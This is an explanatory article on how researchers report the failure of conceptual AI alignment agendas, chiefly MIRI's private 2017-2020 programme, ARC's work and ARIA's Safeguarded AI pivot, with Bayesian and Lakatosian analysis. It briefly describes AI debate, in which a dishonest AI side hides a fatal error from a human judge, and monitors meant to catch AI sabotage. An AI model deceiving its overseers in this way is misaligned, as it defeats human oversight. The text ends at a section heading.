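# Reporting the failure of a conceptual AI alignment agenda

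## Conceptual alignment research and what it means to report its failure

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Most of this work is now experimental. Researchers train a model, change something, and measure what happens. A smaller group works mainly in mathematics and prose, on questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or what sort of explanation of a neural network would be good enough to trust. Some of these researchers have said publicly, after years of work, that a line of this research did not succeed. Because no failed experiment settles the matter, outsiders have to rely mostly on the judgement of the people who did the work. This is awkward for anyone who has to act on that judgement, including funders.

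adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, drew a line between the two parts of the field. Conceptual research clears up confused ideas, such as what deception by an AI would consist of, and looks for approaches to the problems that then come into view. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing machine learning to them. One team can do both. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that dates from 2000, asked under the post where software experiments far outside mainstream machine learning belonged. adamShimi answered that the experiments were applied research and the rest was conceptual.

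A *conceptual alignment agenda* is a sustained programme of theory or argument about making AI systems safe, whose progress nobody can measure with experiments or benchmarks. It may well include code. MIRI later described its main programme of 2017 to 2020 as engineering-heavy, but its leaders still judged it by how much hope they had left in it.

The standard short example is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, which MIRI made its focus from 2013. Textbook models separate the agent from its environment, with a fixed channel between them. But a real AI program runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, and it may be able to prove things about its own behaviour, which can lead to odd results. Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note, and does so by searching for proofs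 of what each choice would lead to. It can find a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and so take the five. The statement it proved is then true, because the program never took the ten, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false premise as true.

In the same discussion with adamShimi, Bensinger said that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one would align a very capable AI and immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, which they hoped to resolve quickly. He argued that being confused about such basic things is a sign that you are badly placed to find good designs, much as someone unsure whether chess is computable would be badly placed to write a good chess program. adamShimi doubted that there was time to work through such puzzles, and thought that if advanced AI came out of ordinary neural networks, aligning those was what mattered.

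Partial progress is harder to recognize in agent foundations than in experimental work, which has a baseline for comparison. If a new monitoring method catches no more sabotage than the old one, it has failed on that test, and anyone with the model can rerun the test. But a theorem about ideal agents can be correct, new and elegant without bringing anyone closer to a safe system. Ordinary peer review is also little help, since, as adamShimi saw it in 2021, machine learning conferences almost never published conceptual alignment work.

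The working method can make this worse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory, rejects an algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually break down. They can therefore discard most proposals without building anything. ARC acknowledges that it may miss approaches that exploit the structure of realistic models. The method also makes progress harder for outsiders to see, because a good year may consist largely of rejected ideas. Some agendas lack milestones more than others, and researchers can do something about it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano called ARC's current programme a falsifiable technical bet and thought that a failure could well become apparent within six to twelve months.

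### Who pays, and what they can see

Conceptual alignment research earns no revenue, so it depends on grants and donations. The funder mentioned most often is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded AI safety since 2015, mainly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and now pools money from other donors as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, after several recommenders separately rate the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, and it also funded an incubator meant to produce new conceptual alignment researchers. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs high-risk research through programme directors who choose a technical aim and pay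 outside teams to pursue it. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Individual donors provide the rest. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of the support that MIRI listed for 2020, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller contributors supplied the remainder.

In grantmaking, general support is money for an organisation as a whole, which decides how to spend it. A renewal is a further grant to someone whose current one is running out. Considering a renewal is a natural time for a funder to ask what the current grant has achieved.

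An *accountable output* is anything a grant produced that lets a funder or outsider answer that question, such as a proof, a dataset, a working program or a paper that a specialist can check for mistakes. For much conceptual work, such outputs are scarce or only loosely connected to the aim. Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledged in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that when the ultimate goal is hard to measure, as with lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, its staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings of grants. A funder of conceptual alignment research is therefore relying on its own judgement of certain people and ideas, and needs a way to find out whether that judgement was good.

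### Five kinds of negative statement

A *failure report* is a public statement by the people who did the work that an agenda, or a central part of it, did not achieve what it set out to do. Researchers say several different things that readers tend to file under that heading:

- They abandon the agenda. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".
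- They withdraw or qualify a result. In May 2023 Alex Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a formal account of why many different goals favour gaining power, calling it correct in its narrow claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment".
- They identify a specific obstacle. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that in a debate between two AIs before a human judge, the dishonest side can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate.
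- They stop, or scale back, because the work is too slow for the time left. MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that research would probably rank below policy and communications, since alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough.
- They leave, and explain their doubts. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, set out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he had become very sceptical that its plan could work.

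Only abandonment fits the definition without argument. Turner's theorems are as true as they were before; he took back a claim about their relevance, because he had come to think that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for their problem and thought it might be an important limitation, which is some way short of declaring debate dead. Matolcsi was making a forecast about work that his former colleagues still thought promising. (ARC put his criticism on its own website and recommended it to readers, but went on with the agenda.)

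"Too slow" is the most ambiguous of these, because it is a claim about both the work and how much time remains before very capable AI arrives. Someone who expects twice as many years could accept every fact in such a statement and sensibly continue the research. It is also hard to separate from abandonment. Soares gave slowness as part of his reason for losing hope in 2020. Bensinger, in comments from mid-2022 under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), first wrote that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, felt their past alignment research had failed. He later explained that, as he understood them, some of the work had borne fruit, but too slowly to make the difference they wanted. A reader who saw only the first comment would take away a different message.

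### Whether a failure report is worth paying for

The main argument for counting a failure report as a research output is that it changes what other people do. If writing up a dead end takes a researcher two months and has a one-in-three chance of saving another researcher a year, the expected saving is four months, twice the time spent on the write-up, even if only one reader could benefit. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem too high for a small field where people choose topics by reading one another's posts. The debate result had roughly this kind of effect. Theorists later restated the obstacle in terms of computational complexity, as a strategy that takes little computation for the dishonest side but leaves the honest side with a far harder problem, and they treated it as something new debate protocols had to get around.

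Reporting failure also helps the funder. Coefficient Giving observes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops because, while a company that never turns a profit eventually runs out of money, nothing comparable pushes charitable money away from what isn't working. In conceptual research, the grantee is often the first to know that the work has failed, and may be the only one who ever knows. A funder who isn't told may well renew the grant, while one who is told can review the original decision and ask whether it misjudged the people, the idea or just the odds.

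In his 2022 comments, Bensinger asked for more long shots, not for failure reports. He wanted research where "this particular direction seems unlikely to succeed" but success would help a great deal in the situation MIRI actually expected to face. He added that a direction likely to succeed would be better still. He thought too many researchers were choosing problems that looked more tractable only because they had assumed the hard part away. Since nobody knows in advance which directions will succeed, he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of angles, after which a large part of the field could move to whichever had done best.

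Bensinger did not spell out what this requires of the researchers whose angles fail, who by his own description would be nearly everyone. The field has to know how the other directions turned out before it can move to the best one. If researchers on failed long shots go quiet, or describe their side results as progress, newcomers can't tell a direction that somebody tried hard and gave up on from one that nobody has tried. So I think a funder who accepts his argument for long shots has already accepted most of the argument for paying people to report how they turn out.

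A report that a theory failed is easy to write and hard to verify because, unlike a failed experiment, there are no data in which a sceptic can look for a bug. A strong team that worked hard for three years and a weak one that lost interest after three months can publish much the same paragraph. If funders reward that paragraph, every grantee will have something to hand in, regardless of effort.

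MIRI's 2020 statement shows how little information an outsider may have about why an agenda failed, even when there is no reason to doubt anyone's sincerity. MIRI kept most of the research private by default, and Soares wrote that he did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. Another team should perhaps try again if the execution was poor, but not if the theory was flawed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a participant asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, described a research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet that had produced "(essentially) nothing". It may have been the right bet, but this part of the answer contained nothing such a funder could test.

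Negative verdicts can also be wrong or go out of date. Matolcsi warned his readers that he had never fully understood the thinking of the people who led ARC's agenda and had probably misrepresented some of it. In a 2026 reply, ARC conceded that one of his targets, the idea that some facts about a network's computations would have to go unexplained, had been a real worry at the time, but said it had since dropped the idea. Another critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, later published *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* and introduced it as a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post". This risk of error complicates the calculation about two months and a year, because a mistaken failure report can steer people away from a direction that would have worked. If that direction is one of Bensinger's long shots, where nearly all the value lies in the rare success, the loss could outweigh many saved years.

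The objection is much weaker against some of the five kinds than against others. A funder who doubts the debate result can give the post to a complexity theorist and ask whether the obstacle is real, without trusting Barnes or Christiano about how hard they tried. Turner's note can be checked in the same way, because the theorems and their assumptions are available to read. A statement that the leaders of a private programme have lost hope in it may be just as honest and much more important, but the funder has nothing to give a theorist to check.

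## Deciding that a line of theory has failed

A theorist who suspects that an agenda has failed can rarely say exactly when it failed. The evidence of failure comes in several forms, some much stronger than others.

The clearest evidence that a line of theory has failed is a proof that what it seeks cannot exist. Even a proof rarely settles the matter, because it depends on assumptions, and researchers can look for a version of their goal to which those assumptions don't apply. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote a dialogue about how this happens in mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes. A class is discussing Euler's rule that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is two. One student produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the result is four, and another tells the teacher to surrender.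 The teacher admits that the criticism is severe but keeps the proof, because it breaks the original claim into smaller ones. Something close to the refuted claim often survives. An alignment theorist facing an impossibility proof can revise the goal in the same way, but then has to ask whether the revised version would still make any AI system safer.

A difficulty that returns each time researchers repair a scheme is weaker evidence of failure. After enough rounds, it is reasonable to suspect that the difficulty is inherent in the problem, but the next repair might still work, or the researchers might drop the part that causes the trouble, as ARC did with one of Matolcsi's targets. Other agendas keep producing correct results that are irrelevant to the original aim. Turner came to think this of his theorems about power. It is hard for the researchers themselves to notice, because each new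 theorem feels like progress.

Neither slow progress, which Soares cited in 2020, nor an outside event implies that the theory is wrong. An outside event can make a line of work unnecessary even when the work is going well.

### What three empty years are worth

Usually the only evidence that a line of theory has failed is that the important result hasn't come. There is no impossibility proof and no dramatic outside event. How much the missing result should count against the theory depends on how soon it was expected, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly.

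Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of being workable. If it is workable, it yields a key result with a probability of 30% in any given year. If it isn't, it never does. Call the initial chance p, the yearly rate r and the number of years without a result n. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the agenda is workable after all:

P(workable after n empty years) = p(1 − r)ⁿ / (p(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − p)

A workable agenda would go three years without a key result with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The formula then gives 0.0686 / 0.8686, so three such years lower the 20% to about 8%. If the yearly rate is 10% instead, a workable agenda would go three years without a key result with probability 0.729, and the 20% falls only to about 15%. At that rate, it takes ten years without a key result to get down to 8%.

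The verdict therefore depends largely on which rate the researcher picks. A researcher who picks it after the three years have passed can always say that work this deep was never going to pay off quickly, and may sincerely believe it. Someone who starts by giving the two rates equal weight ends up at about 12%, but also now thinks that, if the agenda is workable, the slow rate is about twice as likely as the fast one. That makes another year without results easier to excuse.

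Silence is therefore weak evidence of failure unless somebody stated in advance how soon to expect results. Christiano's forecast of six to twelve months for ARC's current programme is one example. The idea is old in the philosophy of science. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, attributed to Karl Popper the view that intellectual honesty means specifying precisely the conditions under which one would give up one's position. A funder can ask in the grant for a date by which to expect results.

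The calculation also applies to side results. If a workable agenda and an unworkable one would produce pleasing lemmas at the same rate, then the lemmas don't change the 20%, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

Judging whether an agenda is too slow requires a second calculation. At the 10% rate, the researcher still gives the agenda a 15% chance after three years. If a result would be useful for another twenty years, the chance of getting one in time is about 14%. If it would be useful for only two more years, the chance is about 3%. Only the forecast of the time left differs. If a failure report gives only the final judgement, "not worth continuing", readers can't tell which part they would disagree with.

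### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing deadline

Popper's rule is stricter than good scientists have usually been. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, when instruments had improved, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. By then astronomers had long accepted the theory.

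In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos wanted a standard that would allow patience with a struggling programme, but not unlimited patience. He judged whole research programmes, where Popper had judged single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members agree to protect, and a surrounding belt of further assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressing as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success. It is degenerating when it can only explain facts after the event, whether they were found by chance or predicted by a rival programme. Lakatos also called a programme degenerating if it predicted new facts only through a series of patches with no coherent plan behind them, which fits the agenda whose obstacle keeps returning.

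Lakatos insisted that nothing could defeat a research programme "in one blow", not even a proof of inconsistency or an experimental anomaly. A programme that has fallen far behind its rival may still recover, and people can judge wisely only in hindsight.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, thought this undermined Lakatos's standards. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer period of advance, so the standards have practical force only with a time limit. But the argument Lakatos had used against hasty rejection also applies to any time limit: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concluded that the standards were either empty, since nobody knew when to apply them, or open to much the same criticism as the ones they replaced.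 He suspected that Lakatos was keeping them as a "verbal ornament".

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He held that one may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but must not "deny its poor public record." He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game but not to deceive oneself about the risk. But he also thought that journals should reject papers from people who stay with a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse to fund them, which would mostly limit them to working in private. He conceded in a footnote that such decisions may be controversial and call for common sense.

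This doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, because a foundation that refuses money has set a time limit, even if it doesn't call it one. The yearly rate in the calculation above completes the answer. It doesn't show how long to wait in general, but it shows how much credibility a particular agenda should lose with each further year of waiting. Feyerabend would presumably ask where the rate comes from. In a new field it is usually somebody's guess, though a guess made beforehand is still better than one made later to fit the outcome.

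Lakatos's reply shows that researchers can publish a poor record of their own work and continue it without contradicting themselves. They can issue corrections like Turner's, or even quite gloomy progress reports, without having to quit. If a funder treats every admission of a bad year as a decision to quit, researchers will admit fewer bad years.

His test needs some adjustment for alignment theory, which offers few new facts to predict. The post *Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", contrasts the classical models of science and mathematics. Scientific theories succeed by correctly predicting observations that nobody has yet made, while mathematical theorems follow from axioms and need not reflect anything in the world. Researchers who study ideal agents want their theorems to be about real minds but have had few real minds of the right kind to check them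 against. The nearest thing to a novel prediction may be a concept that solves a problem nobody designed it for. People will disagree more about whether that has happened than about a star's position.

### Overtaken: the Safeguarded AI programme

In November 2025 ARIA, the British research agency, stopped a large part of its Safeguarded AI programme for reasons that had little to do with the underlying theory. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024. Its original thesis was that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme was meant to demonstrate this and so build agreement that developers should deploy such AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's output against a formal safety specification before anyone acts on it.

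ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had three technical areas. Technical Area 1 (TA1) was to build the mathematical languages and software for writing specifications and proofs. TA2 was to develop the machine learning that would let AI systems use those tools. TA3 was to test the results on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to the programme's funding page, ARIA would award £18 million for TA2 to a single non-profit organisation. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the second phase.

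In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained how the second phase ended. When applications were about to close, he told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. A dedicated team seemed worth much less than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities to come along soon "by default". It had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late until the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

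Dalrymple's evidence was that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models. This is a better basis for stopping than a loss of enthusiasm, because outsiders can examine the same measurements and check later whether general models acquired the skills that TA2 was going to fund. However, he did not cite any threshold of AI progress that ARIA had set in advance for stopping, and by his account the option came up more or less by chance in a conversation.

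ARIA kept much of the programme. It moved the £18 million into TA1 and widened its scope from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA promised not to change the contracts, funding or objectives of the TA1 researchers. It dropped a planned second call for TA3 but let all the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA then shifted the applications strand to cybersecurity, where it is backing eight projects with £22 million. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

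The revised thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gave two reasons for the change: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims at what she calls societal resilience. AI agents write software far faster than anyone can verify it, so ARIA wants an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of agents produce code and designs with machine-checked proofs. The document also lists remaining risks, including the assumption that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. An appendix explains that ARIA now uses the label "TA2", which used to refer to the cancelled strand, for applications.

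Some parts of the programme were refuted and others were overtaken, and the two are easy to confuse. The applications strand had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA wrote that the pace of progress had falsified. An international agreement has not been ruled out, but Ammann now considers it less likely. General AI models overtook the machine-learning strand before it had properly started, so nobody learned whether a dedicated team could have succeeded. The mathematics of TA1 ended up with more funding.

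Whether an idea was refuted or overtaken affects what the next researcher should do. A refuted idea is one to avoid, but an overtaken idea may be sound, and somebody could pick it up again if the outside supply turned out to be worse than expected, for instance if commercial models wrote proofs well but specifications badly. In the calculation, a refutation lowers the chance that an agenda is workable, whereas being overtaken lowers only the value of success. It is also more comfortable to say that an agenda was overtaken, so when a long-running programme gives this explanation, it is worth asking how it was doing before the outside event.

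Progress in AI can also make slow work worth resuming. Ammann describes a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified software, including some on a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. The effort of proving things rose too steeply with the size of the system, and she expects AI tools to change that. Her argument concerns software verification. If it also applied to an alignment agenda that researchers dropped as too slow, their old estimate of its yearly progress would be out of date and the agenda would deserve another look. This would be most convincing where proving theorems was the bottleneck. It would help less in agent foundations, where researchers have often been unsure what to prove.

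### Failed at what?

In 2026 Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations, began publishing a retrospective on the past decade of alignment research. He mainly argued that the field had set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and had mostly done the opposite. He made an exception for agent foundations, which he called the only subfield that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He disclosed his stake in the subfield and said he had been fairly dismissive of such work during his first five years in AI safety.

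People who replied disagreed about whether agent foundations had succeeded, in large part because they measured it against different goals. Ngo asked whether it produced deep ideas. Part of his evidence was a logic professor's opinion that a 2013 paper by Christiano and colleagues, on defining truth in a logic with probabilities, was groundbreaking and belonged in every logic textbook. An early contributor to the field, whose result on cooperation between programs had been the basis for others' work, thought agent foundations did not have much connection to the AI systems that companies are now developing. This person called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money. They could both be right, since the 2013 paper can be a landmark in logic and still be of no use to anyone training a language model.

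Another commenter asked only whether the work had done harm, and argued that MIRI's attempt at technical alignment had at least not made the world's situation significantly worse. A programme that achieves nothing can still compare well with its rivals by that measure. Avoiding harm is a reasonable concern, but the measure doesn't show whether a funder should renew a grant.

People also disagreed about whether the aim was ever achievable. One critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic simplifications. Ngo answered that people could have said the same before Newton, Darwin or Turing, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that looks messy because nobody understands it yet. Someone else remarked that only a few people had come close to seriously trying, compared with the effort put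 into deep learning. That last remark amounts to a claim about the yearly chance of success. If a handful of researchers would be likely to find such a theory only once in several decades, the years without one are weak evidence that it is impossible, and equally weak grounds for expecting it soon.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the same discussions, wrote that around 2013 MIRI had been planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team. He considered this a strategic error on the scale of those Ngo blamed on others. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and getting stuck there did little damage. He also asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. Wei Dai cited the plan as originally stated and what a former employee had told him, and said he could not remember or find any clear retraction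 until much later.

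## MIRI's statements about its own research, 2018 to 2026

Wei Dai could find no clear retraction of the plan MIRI held around 2013. By contrast, Soares announced publicly that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. But outsiders lack a description of the programme itself. Two years before giving up on it, MIRI decided to keep most of the work private, which limits what anyone can learn from its later statements.

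### A private programme

MIRI (2017) said in a fundraising post that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Soares (2018) gave a much fuller account in *2018 Update*, which several colleagues helped write.

Developers build most modern AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network little by little until the network makes fewer errors. Nobody designs the resulting network in detail or fully understands it. Soares expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, would be too opaque to align if developers built it on similar principles, even after big improvements in the robustness of current systems. MIRI therefore started the programme to look for a new foundation for optimisation, as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent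 from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic.

Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty, he had learned concepts that resolved the puzzle. His example from MIRI's own work was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He cared less about the algorithm than about the fact that nobody could have written down any theory of how to do this a few years earlier.

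Soares admitted that deconfusion is very hard to see from outside. He wrote that, for the moment, people had to detect it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and that most outsiders would probably consider the work academic and of no practical interest. He added that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not list them. He was still optimistic. Nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and some hoped it would eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

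Eight months earlier, MIRI was still publishing forecasts of its own progress. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant took over the forecasting from Soares and predicted how far MIRI would get that year in each of five research areas. Such a forecast reveals almost nothing about the content of the research, and donors can compare it with the outcome a year later. Soares made no such forecast for the new directions in November.

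He explained that most of MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", and gave several reasons. Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One was the fear of helping people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of mathematics that its inventor could safely publish. It makes a computer return an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which keeps errors under control but does not make any calculation faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats by itself but which the developers of machine learning relied on heavily. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought it might take years to find out.

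Another reason was that people at MIRI, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and did readers little good. Michael Faraday, for example, filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

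Soares was trying to describe his own thinking, not to convince every rational reader, and he was frank about the disadvantages of keeping research private. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers. It would get less feedback, and people elsewhere could not build on its work. Donors would find it harder to know whether the research deserved their money. He expected to offset some of the trouble with recruitment and to bear most of the other disadvantages in full. His list covered the disadvantages of keeping a working programme private, but not what outsiders would lose if the programme failed.

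### Two years of "steady progress"

In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on the new directions as steady, significant and in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it would like. It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual delays of software development.

In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares, who wrote that progress had been slower than expected but that he had a sense of "steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that one tool, such as order theory (the mathematics of rankings and precedence), suited three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that this groundwork had taken so much time, since he had expected exciting results sooner. He now expected them "reasonably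 soon".

In the same statement, Soares said that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. That is true, but it made his "reasonably soon" forecast compatible with nearly every outcome, since a breakthrough in 2020 would have confirmed it and another year without one would have been normal. He also did not name the three problems that order theory had unified, so a mathematician could not judge whether unifying them was impressive.

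A careful reader could still have noticed that, within a year, MIRI had gone from "in line with our high expectations" to "slower than expected". MIRI disclosed this while asking for money, when it would have been tempting to leave it out. Its research team was about to reach twenty people, and it planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021, which suggests that its leaders believed their own optimism. But MIRI's statements did not give some donors enough information. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, it reported that several had objected to the secrecy itself or had felt unable to compare MIRI with other places to give.

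### December 2020

A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", and this statement is the main case of a failure report in alignment research. Soares described the project as an attempt to develop new and practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. He explained that "largely failed" meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it.

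Read literally, this is a statement about how two people had decided to spend their time. It doesn't mention any theorem that turned out false or program that did not run. Soares also could not say whether the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the theory was to blame. His uncertainty is some evidence that he was honest, because an organisation that mainly wanted to protect its reputation would have blamed the difficulty.

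It is also the part of the statement an outsider would most like to investigate. Poor execution might show up in half-finished software, frequent changes of plan or a team with the wrong skills. If the theory was flawed, there should be at least one approach that followed from it and did not work. If the domain was hard, several quite different attempts might have got stuck at the same point. MIRI had the code, the notes and the people who remembered the work. Soares published none of this detail and may not have had time to go through it himself.

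Part of his explanation was that the field had to be ready before somebody built AGI, so researchers whose work was going slowly enough would do better to give up and look for something with a real chance of succeeding in time. Bayes' rule, again with invented numbers, suggests that this deadline or something else must have contributed a lot to the decision. Suppose that in December 2019 Soares gave the programme a 50% chance of being workable, and that a workable programme had a 50% chance of producing an exciting result within a year. After a year without one, the chance that the programme was workable falls to 33%. This is a serious drop, but most people would keep working on something so important with a one-in-three chance. Either he had started out much less hopeful than he sounded, or he had seen things inside the project that counted against it, or he had come to think that time was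 shorter. Readers cannot tell which of these mattered most.

Many MIRI staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some of them stayed to try to rescue the research. Others moved to different experiments, and some left because the new direction no longer suited their skills. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other people's approaches too, and warned readers not to conclude that those approaches now looked better.

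Many MIRI researchers spent the pandemic year living and working together in fairly remote places. MIRI reported that this shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest being the decision to drop the 2017 programme. That decision might therefore have come later if everyone had stayed in the Berkeley office.

MIRI presented some successful public work in the same document. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agency in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

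MIRI put the verdict before the list of write-ups and at the top of the short summary it posted for forum readers, which suggests that it didn't include this work to soften the bad news. It also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. This is clearly not a partial-success report, which would leave it unclear whether the main aim had failed. The difficulty is that the work a specialist can check line by line, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, isn't the work that failed.

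### The bleak years

MIRI published no further strategy update for three years. It later said that it had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking with other researchers, writing up its background views, and supporting agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. MIRI's next update (2024) quoted Yudkowsky, who had written in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

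The 2018 account helps explain his gloom. Someone who believes that AI built by gradient descent is too opaque to align, and that the attempt to replace gradient descent has failed, has lost his main plan and has no reason to trust anyone else's. MIRI's researchers still believed that such AI was too opaque to align, and the programme's failure did not test that belief.

Roughly a year after MIRI announced the failure, even well-informed people in the same small field did not know whether the failed programme had been theoretical or experimental. In a public discussion in late 2021, one researcher who had read or skimmed most of what MIRI had published since 2014 accused it of contempt for experimental work. A member of MIRI's staff replied that experiments in software had been its main focus for four years. An outside participant then defended the mistake as a natural one, writing that about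 all they knew of the non-public agenda was that it involved Haskell programmers. The staff member agreed that it was mostly MIRI's job to explain its views.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post supposedly announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew it. Since survival looked unattainable, he suggested that people work towards a more dignified end, which would keep them motivated without self-deception. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero.

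Many readers could not tell how seriously to take Yudkowsky's post, because it appeared on April 1 and its closing answer half pretended that it was an April Fool's joke. The reply post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* treated most of the content as serious, because its writer had heard Yudkowsky make essentially the same points at other times of the year. A MIRI staff member posted a clarification, endorsed by Soares and Yudkowsky, which said that only the title and the closing answer were jokes, that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a small survey from the previous year, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of a bad outcome between 66% and 98%.

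One reader answered that this information might have saved MIRI a lot of trouble if it had come out months earlier. The reader added that people had heard Yudkowsky dismiss MIRI's own approach and most others, and that some felt abandoned because he had not said what they should do instead. The staff member conceded that MIRI was overdue for a post explaining its strategy.

The April post reported failure more bluntly than the December 2020 statement but was less useful. "We did not solve alignment" was true of everyone in the field, and Yudkowsky did not say which part of MIRI's research had gone wrong or why. The joke also gave anyone who disliked the message a reason to ignore it.

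### The turn to policy

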